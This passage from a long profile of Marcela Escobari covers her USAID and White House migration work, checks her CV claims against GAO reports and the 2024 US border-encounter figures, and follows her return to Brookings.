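When Biden nominated her again, Escobari said her three priorities were COVID-19, security and migration in Central America, and better government across the region. She also told senators, drawing on her years studying American workers, that Appalachia needs inclusive growth as much as Antigua does.

The administration had made its main decisions on Central America before the Senate confirmed her. The White House published its Root Causes Strategy in July 2021, covering the economy, corruption, human rights, gang crime and violence against women. In November, USAID announced Centroamérica Local, a five-year, $300 million plan to fund local organizations directly. She had favored local organizations in her first term, but she inherited this plan and had to carry it out.

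In her second term, she continued to address the root causes of migration and added work on legal routes to the United States and help for migrants who settled elsewhere in Latin America. Helping those migrants was also part of the Los Angeles Declaration, a 2022 regional agreement that she later coordinated from the White House.

The legal route was the H-2 visa, which lets foreigners do seasonal work on farms and in other businesses. USAID helped the governments of El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras recruit workers and match them with American employers. In *Fiscal Year 2024 Western Hemisphere Budget Request* (2023), her testimony to a House subcommittee, Escobari said the number of recipients had more than doubled to almost 20,000. She later told the Senate that matching took a third as long as it had two years before. This is one of her clearest results, though it also depended on employers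 wanting the workers and other agencies granting the visas. It was also small, since the visas equaled about 4% of border encounters with people from the three countries in fiscal year 2023, which GAO's *Central America* (2024) puts at about 495,000.

Host countries' policies affected far more people. More than 7 million Venezuelans had left home by 2023, most of them for other parts of Latin America. Colombia and Ecuador gave many of them legal status, which let them work, open bank accounts and send their children to school. USAID helped both governments carry out these policies, and Escobari asked Congress for $83 million for integration in Colombia, Peru, Brazil and Ecuador. She says in her CV that she tripled USAID's funding for this work. The governments deserve most of the credit, since they took the political risk. Escobari warned the Senate that xenophobia and the cost of services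 were making the policies fragile. But a migrant who can work legally in Bogotá has less reason to go north, so legal status can reduce migration before a whole country becomes safer.

### Elections in Guatemala and Venezuela

In August 2023 Guatemalans elected Bernardo Arévalo, who had campaigned against corruption, and prosecutors then tried to undo the result. Escobari told the Senate in September that USAID's support for election observers and civic groups had increased public confidence in the vote, but she mainly credited Guatemalan election officials, community organizations and ordinary citizens. Her assessment seems right, since Arévalo took office in January 2024 after months of protests led by indigenous groups, and outside money could support such efforts but not replace them.

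She asked for $50 million for Venezuela, partly to make the 2024 election more competitive and fraud more damaging to President Nicolás Maduro. She said she was "not naive" about the chances of a fair vote. Her CV lists Venezuela with Guatemala and Ecuador as "electoral openings", but in July 2024, three months after she left USAID, Venezuela's electoral authorities declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results.

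Her CV also lists Freedom House's Palmer Prize, which honors diplomats and officials for defending democracy. She received it in 2024 on behalf of USAID.

### Haiti

Haiti was the hardest place for the bureau to work, because gangs controlled much of the capital. Escobari described health, economic and governance programs worth more than $150 million a year in *Written Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). USAID's partners ran over 160 clinics that provided a quarter of the country's health services, and vaccinated 76,000 children a year.

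She also testified that the cholera outbreak that began in October 2022 had killed about 800 people, compared with more than 10,000 in the one that began in 2010, and she attributed the difference partly to years of US support for the health ministry. The comparison is somewhat generous, since the second outbreak was only nine months old. Most of the groundwork came before her term, but keeping clinics open while public order collapsed was still an achievement.

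Security and politics in Haiti went much worse. In June 2023 USAID signed a three-year award, starting with $12.5 million, for social services, jobs and help for young people in gang-controlled neighborhoods. It also started a program to prepare for elections and worked with the Organization of American States to distribute three million identity cards. Escobari acknowledged that lasting progress would require much better security. When she left in April 2024, Haiti still had not held an election and the gangs were stronger.

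### Slow results and weak measurement

The Republicans who controlled the House Foreign Affairs Committee titled the June 2023 hearing on her budget *Ignoring Our Allies in the Western Hemisphere*. GAO's auditors were more specific, arguing that nobody could say how well the Central American programs were working.

GAO's *U.S. Assistance to Central America* (2019) covered $2.4 billion and 370 projects in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras between fiscal years 2013 and 2018. Results were mixed. In fiscal year 2018, USAID's job training reached 1,376 people in Guatemala against a target of 1,000, but only 651 in Honduras against a target of 5,000. U.S. agencies trained 12,557 police, judges and other justice workers, more than five times the target. But GAO found little information on whether the countries had become richer, safer or better governed, and contractors and other project partners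 had not consistently collected the data needed to tell.

GAO recommended that the State Department produce one plan for measuring the work of every agency involved. The department objected that it couldn't give orders to other agencies, but in 2023, during Escobari's second term, it published results that covered those agencies. GAO then closed the recommendation. The new report was more complete, but many of its figures still measured activities such as training police and feeding students, and didn't show whether fewer people decided to leave.

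It is fair to blame the suspension for some of the programs' poor results. Devex reported that the suspension cut fiscal year 2018 funding for the three countries by 87% from the year before. USAID missed 35 of its 182 targets in fiscal year 2019, according to GAO. Emergencies also competed with long-term work. The largest share of aid to the three countries in fiscal year 2021 went to disaster relief and COVID-19, according to an outside review reported by Devex.

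GAO's 2024 report covered Centroamérica Local and criticized work done during Escobari's own term. Many small grants to local groups need more supervision than a few large contracts, and the missions didn't have enough staff to provide it. The new embassy compound in Guatemala was too small for all of USAID's staff. The missions had not assessed the fraud risks of particular programs, and USAID did not require staff or partners to take fraud training. But local groups told the auditors that they had more say in designing projects than in earlier efforts, and GAO considered the initiative too new to judge its effects. USAID accepted all three recommendations and had carried out two by early 2025.

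Escobari can't be blamed for most of what GAO criticized in 2019, since she had been in office for only eight of the months it covered. Her second term is harder to excuse, because she had promised senators a focus on data both times and the bureau had helped start the Clemens study. That study did not test whether USAID's own programs reduced violence enough to keep people at home, and the agency still had little evidence on this when she left.

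### The end of USAID

The second Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had opposed Escobari's confirmation, announced that the government was canceling 83% of USAID's programs. In July, the State Department took over what was left.

USAID had told GAO that it would fix the staffing shortage in Central America by February 28, 2025. By then the administration was putting most of the agency's staff on leave, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. In Haiti, where a quarter of health services depended on USAID's partners, the cuts put basic care at risk. Centroamérica Local was just over three years into its planned five when the freeze began, ten months after GAO had called it too new to evaluate.

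## White House migration coordinator and return to Brookings

In April 2024 Escobari left USAID for the National Security Council. As a special assistant to the president, she coordinated US work on the Los Angeles Declaration on Migration and Protection. President Biden and other leaders from the Americas had launched the declaration in June 2022, and 22 countries endorsed it. She held the post until Biden left office in January 2025.

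### How the declaration worked

The declaration is a set of principles, according to *Translating Principles into Action*, a commentary by the Migration Policy Institute, a Washington research group. Its commitments are voluntary. Governments agreed to help migrants settle where they were, open more legal routes and enforce their borders humanely. They then announced their own measures at ministerial meetings, where the United States announced new aid. According to her CV, Escobari's job was to set priorities with the State Department, Homeland Security and USAID and lead diplomacy with the other 21 countries.

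Two of these meetings took place while she was coordinator. Guatemala hosted the first on May 7, 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced $578 million in aid there, according to the White House's *Third Ministerial Meeting on the Los Angeles Declaration on Migration and Protection* (2024). Blinken hosted the second in New York on September 25 and announced another $686 million. The White House's *Fourth Ministerial Meeting on the Los Angeles Declaration on Migration and Protection* (2024) also reports that the countries agreed to set up a permanent secretariat and that Colombia would chair the group for the next year. Escobari writes in her CV that she led both meetings, but Blinken headed the American side at each, so she probably means that she ran the preparations.

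Much of the work concerned regularization, or granting legal status to migrants already living in a country. Ecuador extended its program to cover about 100,000 more Venezuelans, and Colombia planned to give legal status to up to 600,000 parents and guardians of children who already had it. Some other pledges were vaguer, such as Panama's announcement that it intended to begin a process.

The United States also ran Safe Mobility Offices in Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Guatemala. Migrants could learn there which legal routes were open to them and apply for refugee resettlement without first traveling to the US border. In May 2024 the Guatemalan offices, which had served only Guatemalans, opened to Hondurans, Salvadorans and Nicaraguans. A related program called Labor Neighbors was meant to match migrants with jobs across the region, but it had barely started when Biden's term ended.

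The third tool was visa policy. In *Managing Migration Under Pressure*, Escobari and Alex Brockwehl (2025), formerly the National Security Council's director for migration cooperation, explain why countries needed to coordinate it. When Mexico began requiring visas from Venezuelans, who had been flying in on their way north, many instead walked through the Darién Gap, a stretch of jungle between Colombia and Panama. Mexico's rule had moved the problem to those two countries. Ecuador's decision to end visa-free travel for Chinese citizens in July 2024 was more successful, and the number of Chinese migrants crossing the Darién soon fell by nearly 90%.

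### The figures in her CV

In her Brookings CV, Escobari reports that she mobilized $1.2 billion in 2024, that her diplomacy led to 11 new regularization programs and 300 "visa harmonization actions", and that the regional response helped more than 4.5 million migrants and refugees settle in Latin America.

The $1.2 billion matches Blinken's two announcements, which total $1.264 billion. Escobari describes it as money for regularization and integration, but the White House said it also covered food, shelter, health care and security assistance. The White House defined the 300 visa actions as measures to restrict travel intended solely for irregular migration.

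The 4.5 million total accumulated over several years. In 2021, before the declaration existed, Colombia announced its ten-year status for Venezuelans, which accounts for about 1.9 million people. Peru had given status to 875,000 by the end of 2023. Most of the people in the total therefore got their status through decisions governments made before Escobari reached the White House, although USAID had supported several of the programs while she led its Latin America bureau. The 11 programs may not all be new either, because Escobari and Brockwehl also give 11 as the total number of countries that had adopted such policies.

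### How far crossings fell

Her Brookings profile says that the regional response contributed to a fall of over 70% in irregular migration at the US border in 2024. Her CV says over 75%, and *Managing Migration Under Pressure* says over 80%. The official figures come from the Border Patrol, which counts encounters, mostly arrests of people who cross between official entry points. Someone who tries twice may count twice. Gramlich (2026), in *Migrant encounters at the U.S.-Mexico border are at their lowest level*, a Pew Research Center analysis, lists the monthly totals:

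| Month | Encounters | Fall since December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 249,740 | – |
| January 2024 | 124,215 | 50% |
| February | 140,641 | 44% |
| March | 137,473 | 45% |
| April | 128,895 | 48% |
| May | 117,905 | 53% |
| June | 83,532 | 67% |
| July | 56,400 | 77% |
| August | 58,009 | 77% |
| September | 53,858 | 78% |
| October | 56,515 | 77% |
| November | 46,609 | 81% |
| December | 47,320 | 81% |

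All three percentages are correct if the baseline is December 2023, but that was the month with the most crossings on record. Crossings fell 62% from January to December 2024, and the 2024 total was 48% below the 2023 total. About 60% of the fall from the peak had already happened by April, when Escobari took the job. Crossings still fell 63% between April and December.

Some of the people who stopped crossing illegally came through official entry points instead. CBP One, a phone app, let up to 1,500 migrants a day in Mexico book appointments at the border. The administration wanted this shift because officials could check people before they arrived. Monthly encounters at the southwest border, which include these arrivals, fell by about two-thirds, from 300,000 to just under 100,000, a smaller drop than in illegal crossings alone.

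### What caused the fall

Mexican enforcement was the main reason for the first drop. In December 2023 Blinken and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas visited Mexico and secured stricter enforcement there, including restored funding for the country's migration agency. Mexican officers set up checkpoints on the main routes and moved many migrants back to the south of the country. US Customs and Border Protection attributed the sudden fall in early January to stricter enforcement and the usual seasonal pattern, Newsday reported. Mexico continued the effort, recording more encounters with migrants than the US Border Patrol in every month from May 2024 to March 2025, according to a 2025 analysis by the Migration Policy Institute.

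The second drop followed Biden's asylum restrictions of June 2024. They barred most people who crossed illegally from getting asylum once crossings averaged 2,500 a day over a week, and the bar stayed in place until crossings had been below 1,500 a day for 28 days in a row. Border officers also stopped asking migrants whether they were afraid to go home, so migrants had to mention their fear unprompted. Crossings fell by 52% between May and July. Mayorkas credited the restrictions, according to OPB's *Border crossings in December trend low as Biden administration wraps up* (2025). The human rights group WOLA also called the restrictions the main reason for December's low numbers in its *Weekly U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2025).

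The two measures reinforced each other. By reducing arrivals, Mexico made it much more likely that someone who crossed illegally would be sent back. The Border Patrol could put about 27,000 people a month into fast-track deportation, and the Migration Policy Institute's *With New Strategies At and Beyond the U.S. Border, Migrant Encounters Plunge* found that the June rule did not change that capacity. It would have covered only about a tenth of the people who crossed in December 2023, but it covered half of those who crossed in September 2024. The share released into the United States to wait for a court date fell from 65% in October 2023 to 17% in September 2024.

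Escobari and Brockwehl argue that enforcement worked because migrants also had legal alternatives. Besides CBP One, the main alternative was CHNV, a parole program that let up to 30,000 Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans a month fly to the United States if they had an American sponsor. They cite a 2024 paper by Michael Clemens, who found that a 10% rise in lawful crossings reduces unlawful ones by 3% within ten months. That effect is useful but small compared with the fall in unlawful crossings in 2024. Even doubling lawful crossings would reduce unlawful ones by only about 20% to 30%, depending on how one extrapolates.

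Their report also contains evidence that is awkward for this argument. After officials paused CHNV to check its sponsors, arrivals under the program fell from 1,000 a day in June 2024 to fewer than ten a day in October, yet illegal crossings did not rise. Escobari and Brockwehl take this as proof that the combination of policies had changed migrants' behavior. A simpler explanation is that by then enforcement was the main thing holding crossings down, though CBP One was still open and may have absorbed some of the demand.

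Regularization better explains why crossings weren't even higher than why they fell. When Colombia excluded Venezuelans who arrived after January 2021 from its ten-year status, more of them moved on toward the United States. Chile's stricter rules for Haitians that year had a similar effect, and thousands of Haitians ended up under a bridge in Del Rio, Texas. But millions of Venezuelans already had legal status in South America when crossings reached their record in December 2023, so something else must have changed in 2024.

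Panama's US-funded deportation flights were too few to explain much of the drop in migration. They had removed 629 people by October 2024, while more than half a million had crossed the Darién in 2023. WOLA suggested that some migrants may also have stayed away in the last two months of 2024 because Trump had won the election.

A regional response therefore contributed to the fall, if that response includes Mexico's crackdown. Escobari's contribution was probably modest. Blinken and Mayorkas had secured Mexico's cooperation before she arrived, and the president decided on the asylum restrictions. Her work on visas and with other governments probably helped keep the numbers down, but nobody has estimated by how much.

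### Her own assessment, and her critics

*Managing Migration Under Pressure*, published in July 2025, is partly a defense of policies that both authors had helped to run. It is also fairly candid about what went wrong:

- The administration was slow to prepare for the end of Title 42, a pandemic rule that let officers expel people quickly but without penalties for trying again. Repeat encounters rose from 7% in 2019 to 27% in 2021.
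- Cities such as New York, Chicago and Denver had to house new arrivals who could not yet work legally. More than $1.6 billion in federal help eventually became available, but much of it came late and with restrictions.
- Biden's early emphasis on compassion probably encouraged some people to come, and the administration then "lost the messaging war".
- The new legal routes were temporary measures that a president had created without Congress, so the next president could cancel them.

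People who wanted a tighter border have a good argument that the administration waited too long. Biden imposed the June 2024 restrictions without a new law, and crossings halved within two months. Escobari and Brockwehl reply that he had first tried to get a bipartisan border bill through Congress, and that enforcement lasts only if migrants have legal alternatives.

So far the numbers under Trump don't support that second claim. The Border Patrol has recorded fewer than 10,000 encounters a month since February 2025, and the 6,478 in December 2025 were 86% fewer than a year earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Dec FY26 Border Brief* (2026). The Migration Policy Institute warned in 2025 that crossings had also fallen at the start of Trump's first term and then rebounded. They rose from 11,127 in April 2017 to 28,995 that December and 132,856 in May 2019. There was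 no similar rebound in 2025. But this doesn't show that the United States can manage migration alone, because Trump still relied on Mexico and used the threat of tariffs to get its help.

Rights groups made the opposite complaint, that Biden's restrictions violated US and international law by refusing asylum to people because of how they had entered. The fall in crossings doesn't resolve this objection, because the count includes people with good asylum claims. Many were stuck in Mexico waiting for an appointment. Mexico deported only 2% of the migrants it stopped in the first eight months of 2024 and moved many of the others south, where they could apply for asylum, leave or try again. Visa restrictions have the same weakness, since they also stop people fleeing persecution. Escobari and Brockwehl acknowledge that the asylum rule was controversial and that officials debated it at length,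 but they still think a similar measure may be vital in a future crisis. They want more places where people can apply for protection far from the border. That would be a reasonable answer if the offices were large enough, but by Escobari and Brockwehl's count the Safe Mobility Offices resettled only around 30,000 people.

### What Trump ended

The Trump administration canceled CBP One as soon as it took office, stopped admissions under CHNV and closed the Safe Mobility Offices. It kept Biden's asylum restrictions, so people at the Mexican border no longer had a practical way to seek asylum. It also suspended refugee resettlement for almost everyone except white South Africans and abandoned the Los Angeles Declaration.

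People who had used the legal routes were hit hardest and now risked becoming undocumented. By July 2025 the administration had revoked the status of about 531,000 people who had come through CHNV. It had also ended, or planned to end, Temporary Protected Status for nearly 800,000 others, most of them Venezuelans and Haitians. Many of these decisions faced court challenges. The Migration Policy Institute had warned in October 2024 that the parole programs left people in "twilight statuses" with no route to permanent residence.

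Legal status in Colombia, Peru and the other host countries did not depend on Washington in the same way, so regularization is the most durable part of the policy Escobari coordinated, though it accounts for little of the 2024 decline.

### Back at Brookings

Escobari returned to Brookings in 2025 as a senior fellow. In *A migration policy in the national interest*, an interview on her return, she said she wanted to study what had worked during the migration crisis, help Latin American countries learn from one another's integration programs, and look at European policy. She called this work and her earlier research on American workers "two sides of the same coin", because migrants can complement local workers and start businesses that hire them, though she said this does not happen automatically. The Center for Global Development also made her a nonresident fellow that year.

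Her main proposal is to let the number of work visas rise when workers are scarce and fall when jobs are scarce. In 1990, Congress set the basic annual limit on H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, at 65,000. It also allows 66,000 H-2B visas a year for seasonal jobs outside farming. Escobari and Brockwehl want an independent commission to recommend changes to these limits every year. They also support visas that would steer migrants to places with unfilled jobs, which might have spared New York and Chicago some of the strain. Their proposals for skilled workers cover the number and type of visas but not the fees employers pay.

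She has also opposed taxing remittances, the money that migrants send home. In a June 2025 comment to Devex, quoted in her Brookings profile, she called the idea "distortionary, regressive, and expensive" and pointed out that governments had spent years trying to make these transfers cheaper. A flat tax on transfers would be regressive if poorer migrants send home a larger share of their pay.

With Congress deadlocked, she and Brockwehl have argued in The Hill for narrow reforms, such as faster work permits, fewer asylum loopholes and legal status for people who have lived in the country for many years. She has also looked for Republican partners. In January 2026 she moderated a discussion at Brookings with María Elvira Salazar, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, according to Brookings' *What will 2026 bring for US migration policy*.

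Later that year, Brookings promoted her to vice president and director of its Global Economy and Development program. Her predecessor, the economist Brahima Coulibaly, had left the post by February. Brookings still listed her as a senior fellow on April 3, but her profile from July 8 has the new title, so she probably took over in the spring or early summer of 2026. The program has 75 people and a budget of $20 million, according to a job advertisement reposted by GeoPolist. That is about twice the budget she says she had at Harvard when she left.
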